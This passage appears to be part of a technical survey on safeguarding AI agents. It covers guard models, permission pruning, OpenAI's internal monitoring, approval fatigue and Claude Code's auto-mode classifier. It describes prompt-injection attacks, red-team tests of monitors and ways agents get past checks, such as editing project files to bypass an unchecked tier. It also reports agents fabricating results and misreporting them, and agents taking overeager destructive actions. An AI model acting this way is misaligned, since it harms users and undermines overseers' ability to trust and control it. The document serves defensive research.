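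Another approach is to remove permissions that the task doesn't need. *Aletheia* (Shi, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tests the instruction files that coding agents read when they start work on a project. An attacker can add a line to such a file telling the agent to upload an archive before it begins. Aletheia lists the permissions the file calls for, such as reading the archive, running the transfer program and connecting to the outside server. It then runs the task once with all of them and once more for each permission, with only that one removed.

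If $Y$ is the result with all permissions and $Y^{-p}$ the result without permission $p$, then $p$ is unnecessary when

$$\text{Pass}(Y) \land \text{Pass}(Y^{-p}) \land A^{-p} \subsetneq A,$$

where "Pass" means that the result passes the task's tests, and $A$ and $A^{-p}$ are the operations the agent could perform in each run. The last condition ensures that removing the permission had an effect, since another permission might cover the same file.

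Aletheia flagged all 314 malicious files and 3 of 85 harmless ones. It took an average of 44.35 seconds and cost an average of $0.22 per harmless file. But Shi and colleagues used only one model and one task, renaming a function. That task needs so few permissions that almost any extra request stands out. A permission useless for renaming a function may be essential for publishing a program, so the method has to be repeated for each kind of task.

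Fixing permissions in advance would suit the vendor payments well. In a test copy of the bank, the agent could prepare all three drafts without permission to send money, so the firm could safely withdraw that permission. But the agent would still need permission to create drafts, and it could use that permission to draft a second payment for an invoice the firm had already paid.

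## How do monitoring models judge single steps and whole runs?

Suppose the firm has already paid one of the three November invoices, and the vendor agent drafts a second payment for it. The call satisfies every rule in the policy, since the account number matches and the total stays within €12,240. But a database record from an earlier step lists the invoice as paid. A guard model, a separate model that judges whether an agent's action or trajectory is safe, can take that record into account.

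### The two tasks and how to score them

A step-level guard computes the verdict introduced earlier, $y_t = f(a_t, H_t, u, \mathcal{T})$, before the harness executes the proposed action. In the example, it has to flag the duplicate payment before the draft exists.

A trajectory-level guard judges a record of many steps, usually a finished run, and may also locate the unsafe steps. Wang, Hou and colleagues (2026), in *HINTBench*, write its output as a label $y$, which is 1 for an unsafe run, and a set

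$$\mathcal{R}_\tau = \{(t_1, c_1), \ldots, (t_m, c_m)\},$$

where each $t_i$ is a risky step and $c_i$ is the kind of error. This task is easier in one respect, because the record includes what happened afterwards. If the bank answered the duplicate draft with a warning, a trajectory-level guard could use that answer, but a step-level guard would have to reach its verdict without it.

Researchers score both tasks by counting cases. If $TP$ is the number of unsafe cases the guard flags, $FN$ the number it misses and $FP$ the number of safe cases it flags, then

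$$F_1 = \frac{2\,TP}{2\,TP + FP + FN}.$$

Macro-F1 averages this score with the same score computed for the safe cases. This matters when a test set has many more cases of one kind than the other. HINTBench's synthetic part has 400 risky runs and 136 safe ones, so a guard that labeled every run risky would be right 74.6% of the time but have a macro-F1 of only about 43%.

### A correct verdict can come too late

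A guard that recognizes most unsafe runs may still be useless for prevention if it flags them after the damage. Lin and colleagues measure this for DreamGuard, their own guard, and six others. If $w_i$ is the step of the first warning in unsafe run $i$, $h_i$ is the first hazardous step and $N$ is the number of unsafe runs, the share of runs with an early warning is

$$\frac{|\{i : w_i < h_i\}|}{N}.$$

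Llama Guard 4, a general safety classifier from Meta, flagged 67.4% of the unsafe AgentDojo runs but gave an early warning in only 0.6%. Only warnings before the hazardous step count as early, so a guard that prevents the harm by blocking that step gets no credit. The 0.6% therefore doesn't show that Llama Guard would have let the other runs through. Counting warnings at or before the hazardous step would be more informative.

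DreamGuard is a small network that keeps a fixed-size summary of the run, updates it at every step and predicts the state the proposed action would lead to. It uses that prediction to compute one score for immediate danger and another for risk that is building up. It blocks the action if the first score is high and pauses the run if the combined score is high. A check takes about 25 milliseconds on average, while two of the competing guards, which rely on language models, take more than five seconds.

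On SafetyDrift's test runs, DreamGuard gave an early warning in 96.3% of unsafe cases, on average 3.6 steps ahead. On ASSE-Security, another set of labeled agent runs, it did so in only 34.8%. The researchers trained DreamGuard on SafetyDrift, where the type of task predicts violations almost perfectly. Since DreamGuard also receives the task instruction, some of its early warnings there may be based on the task alone. The SafetyDrift percentages also imply a test set of only about 27 unsafe and 27 safe runs. With the same thresholds, false alarms rose from 3.7% of safe runs on SafetyDrift to 29.4% on AgentDojo, so a developer would have to recalibrate the guard for each new setting.

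### Training a guard for single steps

Mou and colleagues trained TS-Guard on about 2,200 individual steps from recorded runs. Each step has three labels: whether the user's request is harmful ($h$), whether the proposed action is linked to an injected instruction ($v$), and whether the action is safe, controversial or unsafe ($y$). The guard writes a short analysis and then predicts all three. The training method is reinforcement learning, in which the model produces several answers to each example and learns to favor those with higher rewards. The reward here is

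$$r = 1 - \tfrac{1}{3}\left(\mathbf{1}[\hat h \neq h] + \mathbf{1}[\hat v \neq v] + \mathbf{1}[\hat y \neq y]\right),$$

where a hat marks a prediction and $\mathbf{1}$ equals 1 if the condition in brackets holds. Each wrong label costs a third of a point. Rewarding all three labels produced fewer false alarms than rewarding the final verdict alone, probably because the guard has to learn why an action is unsafe.

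*StepGuard* trains a guard model on runs written by a language model. The language model first writes a run with one unsafe action, such as a payment that follows an instruction hidden in an invoice. It then returns to the moment before that action and writes two safe continuations. In one, the agent refuses, and in the other it recognizes the danger and finishes the task another way. A fourth run uses the same tools for harmless work. Because payments also appear in the safe runs, the guard can't succeed by learning that payment tools are dangerous.

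StepGuard's labels give a safety verdict and the source of any risk. The two are separate because an agent can read a planted instruction and still act safely. The first stage of training, on 3,000 examples, produced a guard that correctly judged 91.1% of unsafe cases but only 69.3% of safe ones. The second stage, on 4,000 more examples, gave extra weight to whichever group the guard was judging less accurately. Accuracy on safe cases rose to 78.4%, but accuracy on unsafe cases fell to 86.4%.

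TS-Guard's error rates depend heavily on the kind of danger. Its published scores imply that it missed 10.5% of unsafe steps and flagged 7.4% of safe ones in runs from AgentDojo, which tests prompt injection. In runs from AgentHarm, which tests malicious requests, it missed 3.0% of unsafe steps but flagged 46% of safe ones. (These figures count controversial steps as unsafe.) GPT-4o, used as a guard, caught every unsafe AgentDojo step but flagged 62% of the safe ones. Mou and colleagues found that many guards treat an injection in the history as proof that the next action is unsafe.

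*StepGuard* also tests several guards with the same agent, which runs on the open-weight model Qwen3.6-35B-A3B. The AgentHarm score measures how much of the malicious requests the agent carried out, rather than the rate of successful attacks.

| Guard | AgentDojo: attacks succeeded | AgentDyn: attacks succeeded | AgentHarm: harm score | AgentDojo: tasks completed | AgentDyn: tasks completed | AgentHarm: harmless tasks completed |
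|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 25.1% | 21.2% | 22.8 | 89.7% | 73.3% | 70.9% |
| TS-Guard | 6.2% | 13.8% | 5.4 | 92.8% | 70.0% | 58.4% |
| ShieldAgent | 18.1% | 20.0% | 1.3 | 85.3% | 70.0% | 18.7% |
| StepGuard | 1.2% | 9.3% | 3.4 | 90.7% | 66.7% | 52.8% |

StepGuard reduced successful attacks by an average of 77.3% across AgentDojo and AgentDyn. The reduction was 95% on AgentDojo but only 56% on AgentDyn, whose tasks are longer. The tradeoff between preventing harm and completing harmless tasks was clearest on AgentHarm, where ShieldAgent had the lowest harm score but its agent completed fewer than a fifth of the harmless tasks. StepGuard's delay was modest, at about 0.6 seconds per check and 7% of the total time per task.

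### What happens after a warning

When a guard finds an unsafe step, it can stop the whole run, or it can reject the step and let the agent continue. Mou and colleagues compared the two approaches using the same guard, TS-Guard. In their feedback method, TS-Flow, the harness adds TS-Guard's analysis and labels to the agent's context, and the agent chooses another action. The table shows results for a GPT-4o agent under attack on AgentDojo.

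| Setup | Attacks succeeded | User tasks completed |
|---|---|---|
| No guard | 56.2% | 26.9% |
| TS-Guard stops the run | 1.0% | 20.8% |
| TS-Guard returns feedback | 1.2% | 42.8% |

Feedback doubled the number of completed tasks with almost no loss of safety, often by returning the agent to the user's task after an injection had diverted it. Explaining the verdict also helps. In a different set of injection attacks against a Qwen2.5-14B agent, 86.5% of attacks succeeded without a guard, 26.0% when the agent received only the safety rating, and 7.0% when it received the full analysis. Both agents are old models, and newer ones may need less explanation. StepGuard also explains why an action is unsafe, but deployers must decide how the agent should revise a blocked action.

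Neither of these setups involves the user, who may be the only person able to settle a doubtful case. *NEXUS* (Hossain, Nipu and colleagues, 2026) describes a monitor with four possible responses. It checks an agent's entire plan before the first tool runs, using nine fixed rules, a search for sensitive values in the arguments and a statistical risk score between 0 and 1. Each rule violation has a severity from low to critical. The examples below are invented.

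| Response | When NEXUS chooses it | Example for the vendor payments |
|---|---|---|
| Allow | No serious violation and a low risk score | Draft payments for three unpaid invoices |
| Ask for revision | Nothing worse than a medium violation | Open every file in the finance folder to find three invoices |
| Ask for confirmation | A high-severity violation, a single critical one with a risk score below 0.75, or a high risk score alone | Change a vendor's account number because an invoice says so |
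| Block | Two critical violations, or one with a risk score of at least 0.75 | Delete the payment records and send the bank password to an outsider |

NEXUS chose the right response for 64.1% of 128 invented plans, compared with 36.7% for the rules without the risk score. It caught no additional unsafe plans. The whole gain came from 35 plans that NEXUS correctly blocked and the rules alone would have sent to the user. The user therefore has fewer questions to answer and can't approve those 35 plans by mistake.

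NEXUS did worse on 200 plans that Hossain and colleagues wrote without using the vocabulary of its rules, choosing the right response for fewer than half. Forty plans called for a revision, but NEXUS sent 25 of them to the user and allowed the other 15. It also sent the user 35 of the 71 plans it should have blocked. GPT-4o chose the right response for 55.5% of the plans but took about 1.2 seconds per plan, compared with 0.2 milliseconds for NEXUS. It did much better when it only had to tell safe plans from unsafe ones, with an F1 of 0.956, so choosing the right response is evidently harder.

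A plan also doesn't always reveal its purpose. On AgentHarm, where harmful and harmless requests often use the same tools, NEXUS reached an F1 of only 0.591 and the risk score made no difference. It doesn't read the user's prompt, which is where the requests differ.

### Errors without an attacker

These guards were trained mainly on attacks. StepGuard's training examples came from a pool of runs, 62.9% of which contain an indirect prompt injection. HINTBench, from April 2026, instead tests runs with honest users, working tools and no planted text. Its 596 runs average 24 steps. Most are synthetic, and 60 reconstruct cases from a company's office agents. Wang and colleagues sort the errors by which of five constraints the agent broke.

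| Constraint | Question | Example for the vendor payments |
|---|---|---|
| Goal | Did the user authorize this? | The agent sends payments it was asked to prepare |
| Capability | Can the system do this? | It tries to change a record with read-only access |
| Factual | Does the evidence support this? | It invents an account number after a failed lookup |
| Procedural | Did the agent make the necessary checks first? | It drafts a payment without checking the account number |
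| State | Is the agent right about what has already happened? | It drafts a second payment for a paid invoice |

In one HINTBench run, an agent looks up the addresses of several hotels. One lookup fails, but the agent invents an address for that hotel and reports that it retrieved them all. A guard needs to connect that claim with the error message just before it. In longer runs, the two may be many steps apart.

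The next table compares three trained human evaluators with Claude Sonnet 4.6, which had the highest score for detecting risky runs. All figures are F1 scores in percent, and the first is a macro-F1.

| Task | Humans | Claude Sonnet 4.6 |
|---|---|---|
| Decide whether the run is risky | 91.0 | 80.3 |
| Find the risky steps | 89.6 | 59.4 |
| Find them and name the constraint | 81.6 | 45.9 |
| Find them and name one of twelve subtypes | 73.2 | 36.1 |

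Claude Opus 4.6 without extended reasoning scored highest on the last task, at 37.9. More reasoning did not reliably improve scores on any of the tasks.

Finding the step was hard even though a guess counted if it fell within three steps of the right one, a window that covers up to 29% of an average run. The human scores are probably somewhat inflated, because the evaluators trained together with the annotators and the benchmark kept only those synthetic runs on which all three annotators agreed. But that can't explain why human scores barely fell between the first two tasks while Sonnet's fell 21 points. A model can apparently tell from a run's general course that it went wrong without identifying the decision that caused the failure.

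To get closer to the step-level task, Wang and colleagues cut each risky run off just after its first risky action and mixed these shortened runs with 400 beginnings of safe runs. The published scores imply that Sonnet flagged 87.5% of risky runs when it had the full record, but only 40% when the record was cut short. Its false alarms also fell, from 24% to 6.5%, so it called fewer runs risky overall. GPT-5.5 had the best macro-F1 on the shortened runs, at 64.4. An honest mistake often looks like ordinary progress until its consequences appear, and the shortened records leave those out.

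Stronger models have come out since and could well score higher on HINTBench. The test also has no live agent, so it can't show whether a guard's warning would have led an agent to correct its mistake.

### Finding evidence in long records

An agent's record may run to hundreds of steps, with the decisive evidence in two or three. A guard can reread the whole record at every step, which becomes slow and expensive, or keep a running summary, as DreamGuard and MAGE do. But a summary has to discard details before anyone knows which will matter. For example, it might drop the line "invoice 2: paid" because it looks unimportant when the agent first reads it.

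Hong, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *TRACE*, therefore compress the record only after the run is complete. Their method has two parts:

1. The compressor, a language model, receives the entire run followed by 16 trainable vectors. Its internal states at those 16 positions form a compact summary, $S$.
2. The reader, a second copy of the model, receives the entire run again, followed by $S$. From its final internal state $h_{\text{end}}$, it computes the probability that the run is unsafe, $\hat p = \sigma(w^\top h_{\text{end}})$, where $w$ is a trained vector and $\sigma$ turns any number into a probability.

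The researchers trained both parts together, using only a safe or unsafe label for each run, so the 16 vectors learn to collect whatever helps the final verdict. ReDiR compresses the history in a similar way, but uses the result to influence the agent rather than to judge it. TRACE's compression doesn't shorten what the reader has to process. TRACE reads the run twice, so it doesn't help with a record too long for the context window.

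TRACE had the highest accuracy with all four underlying models on all three main benchmarks. It beat ordinary fine-tuning of the same models by 4.9–13.2 percentage points on ASSEBench but by only 0.8–2.9 on R-Judge, whose runs average about five steps. As the text grew longer on LongSafety, a benchmark for long conversations, the safety rate fell from 79% to 76% with TRACE and from 78% to 55% with MAGE. These results support the idea that a summary made with the whole record in view preserves more of the evidence. MAGE's earlier summary has the advantage of being available while the agent can still be stopped.

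### General models and specialized guards

Large general models do better than most specialized guards, but a small guard with suitable training can match them. The table gives average accuracy from the *StepGuard* comparison, which used three benchmarks of whole runs and two of single steps.

| Model | Kind | Whole runs | Single steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | Large general model | 83.0% | 81.3% |
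| Qwen3.5-397B | Large general model | 82.1% | 82.9% |
| Qwen3-4B | Small general model | 70.5% | 79.3% |
| Llama Guard 3 | Guard for harmful text | 46.5% | 77.6% |
| AgentDoG-4B | Guard for whole runs | 74.1% | 52.5% |
| TS-Guard | Guard for single steps | 71.5% | 84.0% |
| StepGuard | Guard for both | 83.0% | 84.8% |

AgentDoG is a guard that judges complete runs and diagnoses what went wrong. The version in the table was trained from Qwen3-4B, so the two rows show the effect of its extra training. Accuracy rose by 3.6 points on whole runs but fell by 26.8 points on single steps, mainly because of false alarms. In a separate breakdown, AgentDoG flagged 98.8% of unsafe actions but also 73.5% of safe ones. If a developer chose it for its results on finished runs and used it to screen a live agent's actions, it would probably block so many safe ones that the agent could barely work.

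ATBench, a set of 1,000 runs averaging nine steps, was the hardest of the whole-run benchmarks for the better models. StepGuard scored 71.2% on it, GPT-5.4 65.9% and AgentDoG 61.9%. StepGuard may have had an advantage, because its data generator samples tools and risks the same way as ATBench. On 100 other runs that people had labeled, StepGuard scored 82% and raised false alarms on 24% of the safe runs.

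General models had a clearer lead on HINTBench. The best specialized guard, ShieldAgent, reached a macro-F1 of 53.2, compared with Sonnet's 80.3. One version of AgentDoG was right in 73.3% of cases, slightly less often than a guard that called every run risky. The comparison wasn't quite even, because the general models' instructions listed the five constraints, while the guards ran with their standard prompts.

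Specialized guards also perform poorly on TraceSafe, a benchmark of complete tool-calling runs. Jiao and Anderson (2026), in *Agent Safety from Within*, tested Qwen3Guard, Llama Guard 3 and AgentDoG on it and measured macro-F1 scores of 34.7–48.6; random guessing would score about 50 on a balanced set.

### Reading a model's internal state

Jiao and Anderson asked whether these guards fail to detect the danger at all, or detect it internally but don't reflect it in their verdicts. They used pairs of TraceSafe runs with identical messages and an identical final tool call. The runs in each pair differ only in the description of the called tool (part of $\mathcal{T}$ in the formula for a step-level guard), which lacks some information in the unsafe version.

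The guards' own scores ranked the unsafe run higher no more often than chance. The researchers then recorded the models' internal states at each layer and averaged the difference between the unsafe and safe runs. A new run's position along the resulting direction serves as its danger score. Scores from the best layers ranked up to 94% of pairs correctly in the guards and up to 98% in general models. When the researchers made the same change to the description of a tool the agent never called, the ranking was close to chance. The guards' internal states therefore contained information about the mismatch that their verdicts did not reflect.

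Harmful text also produced a clear signal, but in a direction nearly unrelated to the one for tool misuse, so a harmful-text detector is a poor substitute for a tool-misuse detector.

The researchers used this finding to build a guard called TACIT. It passes the record of a run through an unmodified open-weight model and takes the internal state $\mathbf{x}$ from one layer. A simple trained classifier then computes the probability that the run is unsafe:

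$$s = \sigma(\mathbf{u}^\top \mathbf{x} + c),$$

where $\mathbf{u}$ and $c$ are the trained values. A more elaborate version combines several layers. The open-weight model only reads the record, so it need not be the model the agent runs on, and TACIT can also judge agents built on closed models.

The September 2026 results, in macro-F1 averaged over six benchmarks, depend greatly on the training data.

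| Guard | Trained on other runs from the same benchmarks | Tested benchmark kept out of training |
|---|---|---|
| TACIT, one layer | 80.7 | 62.6 |
| TACIT, several layers | 86.2 | 65.7 |
| AgentDoG-4B, without this training | 62.3 | 61.1 |

Most of TACIT's lead disappears on unfamiliar benchmarks. On TraceSafe, the several-layer version's score fell from 86.5 to 48.3. TACIT apparently learns features of each benchmark as well as general signs of danger, so a firm would need labeled runs from its own agents to get the higher scores. Its main practical advantage is speed, because it produces a verdict without generating any text. But the study tests TACIT only on complete runs, so it doesn't show whether the same signal appears in time to block an action.

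### How OpenAI monitors its own agents

OpenAI combines several of these methods to monitor the agents its staff use. Its *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026) lists activation probes of the model's internal state, followed by a model-based reviewer, an investigative agent, an automated investigation and a human response. The order suggests that faster checks cover most of the traffic and slower ones examine what those checks flag.

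The stated purpose of monitoring is to let people intervene before an incident escalates. This is a looser requirement than a step-level guard faces, because a monitor can succeed by stopping the second harmful action after missing the first. Monitoring is less useful when the first action is a large payment or the deletion of a home directory. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* accordingly includes monitoring alongside alignment training, sandboxing and safeguards that block actions.

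OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes limited internal use of a model that could work on a task for a long time. OpenAI paused access after the model failed in ways that tests before the internal release had not revealed. Before restoring limited access, the company added new tests and monitoring of whole trajectories, and gave users more control.

*Red-Teaming OpenAI's Internal Agent Monitoring Systems* (Rein and Kaufman, 2026) examined the monitoring system as it stood on July 21 and found gaps in its coverage. OpenAI also audits current internal traffic and tests the system on recorded incidents and simulated attacks.

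OpenAI also uses misalignment flags to compare models. In a simulation with more than 54,000 internal Codex tasks, its newer model GPT-6 Astra received about half as many flags for more serious misaligned behavior as GPT-5.6 Sol. This is good evidence of improvement if the monitoring catches a similar share of each model's misbehavior. If Astra's misbehavior is harder to detect than Sol's, the true difference is smaller.

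## Do automatic approvers catch more dangerous steps than people do?

A guard model can warn about a dangerous call, but an approver still has to decide whether the call runs. The approver was usually the user, who read each proposed command and clicked to allow or reject it. Anthropic, OpenAI and the coding tool Cursor now use a second model as the approver, either by default or as an option. Anthropic's own comparison suggests that the model does this far better than users, at least for commands that look dangerous to any reader. The evidence is much weaker for actions whose danger depends on what the user meant.

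### Approval fatigue

People who approve many permission requests tend to stop reading them, which is known as approval fatigue. Anthropic reported in March 2026 that Claude Code users accepted 93% of permission prompts, and in August it put the figure at 97%.

These rates alone don't prove fatigue, because most commands are harmless and deserve approval. Users also reject commands for reasons other than danger. A 3% rejection rate means 300 rejections in 10,000 prompts, and there could easily be fewer dangerous commands than that. Users reject 39% of the plans Claude presents for approval, which is stronger evidence of fatigue, although a plan also gives them more to disagree with than a single command does.

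Many users avoid the prompts. In June 2026, 49.5% of active users of Claude Code's command-line version had written a rule that lets some shell commands run without asking. Many of these rules cover every command that starts a Python or Node program, which in practice allows almost anything. Anthropic found that 62% of users had either switched off permission checks at some point or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands, and that 25% of interactive sessions started with the checks off. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) reports similar rules among OpenAI's own staff, a sizable minority of whom allowed every command beginning with "python".

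The prompts can also be hard to judge. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) attributes 105 of 290 reported problems partly to user review. In 80 of those cases users had let everything run automatically, and in 31 the prompt showed a command but not its effect on the files. Some cases had both problems. Approving a routine-looking request to run "python3 setup.py" allows whatever the script contains.

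Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026), in *From Delegation to Action Approval*, surveyed 203 developers who use coding agents. Of those who carefully reviewed most or all of the code their agents wrote, 61% still often approved at least one type of action without a close look, compared with 67% of the others. Developers who had heard of a security incident or a worrying practice were more likely to do this than those who hadn't (70% versus 43%), and the difference remained after adjusting for how much they used agents. These are self-reports from volunteers, but they give little reason to hope that warnings about risk will make people read approval prompts.

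The best data on how reviewers change over time come from reviews of finished code, not permission prompts. *Habituation at the Gate* (Yu, Jia and colleagues, 2026) followed 400 people who repeatedly reviewed code submitted by agents. Between the first and last tenth of their reviews, their approval rate rose from 27.9% to 42.4%, and their comments per review fell by 22%. Approval of human-written code fell over a similar period. Some of the increase for agent code may be justified, since the agents may have improved.

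*Oversight Has a Capacity* (Turan, 2026) treats attention as a limited budget and concludes that a guard that sends a person five hundred requests a day can be less safe than one that sends five, because the routine requests use up the attention needed for the dangerous one. Fatigue also makes past approvals a poor basis for new rules. *Let the Agent Do It?* (Salerno, Gao and colleagues, 2026), based on interviews with 18 software practitioners and a survey of 115, advises developers of permission systems not to treat repeated approval as a stable preference.

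### How Claude Code's auto mode decides

Auto mode replaces most of these prompts with a classifier, a model that allows or blocks each call. Anthropic made it the default on several plans in August 2026. According to the *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026), terminal and code-editor sessions now start in auto mode on every plan. A call passes through up to three tiers:

1. **Safe tools and user rules.** Tools that only read or search run immediately, as do calls that match a narrow rule the user has written. Auto mode ignores rules broad enough to allow arbitrary code, such as permission for every Python command.
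2. **Edits inside the project.** These also run without a check, on the reasoning that the user can review them through version control.
3. **Everything else.** Shell commands, web requests, new sub-agents and changes outside the project go to the classifier.

The classifier works in two stages. First, a fast filter outputs yes or no in a single token, with instructions to block when in doubt. If it flags the call, the same model receives the same input again and reasons before deciding. Most calls pass the first stage, so few need the slower reasoning.

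Anthropic deliberately hides much of the run from the classifier. It receives the user's messages and the agent's tool calls, but neither the agent's own prose nor the results of the calls. In the notation used earlier, a step-level guard may use the whole history $H_t$, while auto mode's classifier computes roughly

$$y_t = f\big(a_t, (a_0, \ldots, a_{t-1}), u\big),$$

with every observation $o_t$ removed. Without the agent's prose, the agent can't persuade the classifier that "the user implicitly approved this earlier". Without the observations, text planted in a web page or file can't reach the classifier at all.

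In Anthropic's tests, adding the prose and the results made the classifier worse at detecting overeager actions. Leaving out the prose, the results and the user's messages produced the fewest misses, but the classifier then blocked actions the user had plainly requested.

Hiding the results leaves the classifier without facts the agent has found. In the previous section's example of a duplicate draft payment, the classifier would receive the agent's query to the accounts database but not the result listing the invoice as paid, so it would have no basis for blocking the second draft. Anthropic has since given the classifier a few such facts. For example, it now receives the current state of the code repository before a command that could discard unsaved changes.

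The agent still reads every result, so a separate detector first scans the results for planted instructions. If the detector finds something suspicious, it adds a warning for the agent but lets the text through.

Auto mode's classifier checks a handoff at both ends. When the orchestrator assigns a task, the classifier can refuse it because it can still compare the task with the user's own words. When the sub-agent finishes, the classifier reviews its full list of actions in case something the sub-agent read during the run misled it, but can only attach a warning to the result. If the sub-agent had sent the €12,240, the warning would arrive after the money had left, so the check on the payment call itself would have to stop the payment.

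A blocked call doesn't normally stop the run. The agent receives the reason for the denial and an instruction to find a safer path rather than work around the block. After three denials in a row or twenty in a session, Claude Code prompts the user. If no user is present, it ends the run.

### The March results

Anthropic measured the classifier on three sets of calls:

| | Safe calls blocked (10,000 real calls by Anthropic staff) | Overeager actions missed (52 real cases) | Data theft missed (1,000 synthetic cases) |
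|---|---|---|---|
| Fast filter alone | 8.5% | 6.6% | 1.8% |
| Both stages | 0.4% | 17% | 5.7% |

The 17% is the most relevant figure for ordinary use, but it is based on about nine misses in 52 cases, so the true rate could plausibly be between 9% and 30%. The cases also came from sessions in which an employee refused the action or someone flagged it later, so they don't include overeager actions that nobody noticed. Those may also be harder for a classifier to catch.

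In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the classifier recognized the danger but wrongly concluded that the user had consented to the action. For example, it took "Clean up the PR" (a pull request, which is a proposed set of changes to shared code) as permission for a force-push. In other cases, it treated the user's approval of one action as approval of a similar one. Anthropic tried rewriting the classifier's instructions but found no version whose benefits outweighed its drawbacks. People rarely name every step they want, so a classifier that accepted only explicit permission would block a lot of wanted work.

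A worked example shows what these error rates mean in practice. Suppose that 10 of every 10,000 checked calls are dangerous, which is an assumption, and that the published rates apply:

| | Dangerous calls let through | Dangerous calls blocked | Safe calls blocked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fast filter alone | 0.7 | 9.3 | 849 |
| Both stages | 1.7 | 8.3 | 40 |

The reasoning stage avoids about 800 false blocks but lets one more dangerous call through. About five of every six blocks are still false alarms, because safe calls are much more common than dangerous ones.

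False blocks also add up over a long run. If errors are independent, the chance of at least one false block in 200 safe checked calls is

$$1 - (1 - 0.004)^{200} \approx 0.55.$$

If every false block ended the run, auto mode would be of little use for long tasks. Returning the denial to the agent makes a false block much less disruptive, since the agent can usually find another way. But the other way may be as bad as the blocked step and escape the check, which is why the instruction not to work around a block matters.

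### The comparison with 1,053 people

In August, Anthropic published a direct comparison of people and auto mode. A research vendor recruited 1,053 paid testers, who knew they were in a coding study but not which behavior it would measure. They worked in an environment built for the study, where the software replaced the text of one permission prompt per session with a clearly dangerous command and recorded the tester's choice. The command never ran. Anthropic then gave the same commands to auto mode.

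| | Auto mode blocked it | Auto mode allowed it | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tester refused it | 137 | 6 | 143 (13.6%) |
| Tester approved it | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 (89%) | 116 | 1,053 |

If both approvers had checked every command and either could block it, they would have caught 943, only six more than auto mode alone.

The testers also refused a smaller share of dangerous commands as sessions grew longer, falling from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more prompts, while auto mode's rate stayed the same. This is the most direct evidence of approval fatigue in Anthropic's data, though testers who reached 50 prompts may have differed from the rest in other ways.

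The gap is too large for modest flaws in the study to reverse. But it probably overstates how badly people protect their own work, because the testers were in a borrowed test environment with none of their own files at risk, and they had a paid task to finish. Anthropic also ran the comparison on its own product, and it doesn't report how many safe commands each side refused in the study.

The planted commands may also have favored the classifier. Its main weakness is mistaking a related request for permission. A command swapped in at random is obviously dangerous and usually unrelated to the user's request, so the test gave the classifier few chances to make that mistake. A fair test of this weakness would use commands that follow plausibly from what the user said.

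Willison accepted the case against constant prompts but pointed out that auto mode had still let 11% of the dangerous commands through.

Anthropic's second comparison used real sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged and whose users had agreed to share their data. A model rated the harm in each session from 0 to 10 and judged how explicitly the user had asked for it. Deleting rows from a production database, for example, counted as harm of at least 7. Harm at that level that the user had not explicitly requested occurred in 6.3% of the flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those with auto mode.

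These sessions involved people's own work, which the tester study lacked. But users chose their own mode, so the two groups may have differed in experience and in the kind of work they did. The percentages also apply only to flagged sessions, and Anthropic doesn't give the flagging rates. If, for example, the safety systems had flagged 1% of manual sessions and 3% of auto mode sessions, serious harm would appear in 0.063% of all manual sessions and 0.072% of all auto mode sessions, so auto mode would have the higher rate. The comparison is consistent with auto mode being safer but can't establish it.

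### Tests by Apollo Research and Trajectory Labs

Apollo Research, a British AI safety organization, was one of two outside organizations that tested auto mode with attacks. For two weeks, it inserted synthetic attacks into records of real coding sessions and told Anthropic which ones succeeded. Anthropic improved the classifier, mainly by giving it more information about its surroundings, and Apollo tested it again with attacks that Anthropic had never received. The new version caught about half of the attacks the old one had missed, but missed about 2% of those the old one had caught. Across all the attacks, including those Anthropic had worked with, the miss rate fell from 12% to 7%.

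The attacks were new, so this is good evidence of a general improvement. Apollo designed them to find weaknesses, so the 7% is not an estimate for normal use. Apollo Research's *Red-teaming auto mode* (2026) also lists questions the exercise raised. One is what it means for a user to authorize an action during a task that runs for days. Another is how much context a monitor should receive, since more context helps it judge an action but also exposes it to planted instructions.

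Trajectory Labs, which Anthropic commissioned, tested prompt injection with 72 scenarios, each repeated ten times per model:

| Agent and permission mode | Attacks that succeeded |
|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5, Opus 5 and Sonnet 5, auto mode | 0% for each model |
| Anthropic's latest models, permission checks off | 0.09% on average |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, Codex with automatic review | 5.83% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, Codex with full access | 19.03% |

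The impressive result for Claude mostly reflects the models themselves, because attacks almost never succeeded even with the checks off, which left auto mode with hardly anything to catch. The Codex rows are more informative about approvers, because automatic review cut successful attacks by about 69%. The result of zero successful attacks across 72 distinct scenarios is still compatible with success in up to about 4% of similar ones.

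Trajectory Labs connected both products to a browser in the same way, without the protections in either company's own browser extension. OpenAI had also released a new version of its reviewer by the time Anthropic published the results. Willison (2026) discusses later outside testing that still found failures in auto mode.

### Why ambiguous requests produce far more misses

The least favorable results come from an independent test in April, in which Ji, Li and colleagues (2026, *Measuring the Permission Gate*) found that auto mode missed 81.0% of unauthorized actions. Anthropic's figure is 17%, but the two figures measure different things, and Ji and colleagues don't regard them as contradictory.

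The researchers wrote 128 requests in which the user's goal is clear but the details are not. The requests cover four kinds of system administration: cleaning up branches, canceling jobs, restarting services and deleting old stored files. Within each kind, they varied how precisely the user names the target, how many things the action could affect and how much is at stake. For every request, they listed which targets the agent may change and which it must leave alone. For example, a request might authorize the agent to cancel one job but not four similar ones, some of which are shared.

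Claude Sonnet 4.6 then carried out the requests with auto mode on, and its runs contained 253 actions that changed something. A second model compared each action with the lists, and it agreed well with a human on a sample of 50. The published rates imply these counts for the unauthorized actions:

| Route | Unauthorized actions | Allowed | Blocked |
|---|---|---|---|
| File edits inside the project, which auto mode doesn't check | 51 | 51 | 0 |
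| Calls the classifier checked | 91 | 64 (70.3%) | 27 |
| Total | 142 | 115 (81.0%) | 27 |

The unchecked edits come from the second tier. In the test environment, ordinary project files recorded the state of jobs and stored data. When an agent couldn't find the expected delete command, it often edited these files instead, which had the same effect. The miss rate reached 92.9% for deletions of old stored files. Projects that manage servers through configuration files have the same weakness. Reviewing the edit later through version control doesn't help if an automated system has already acted on it.

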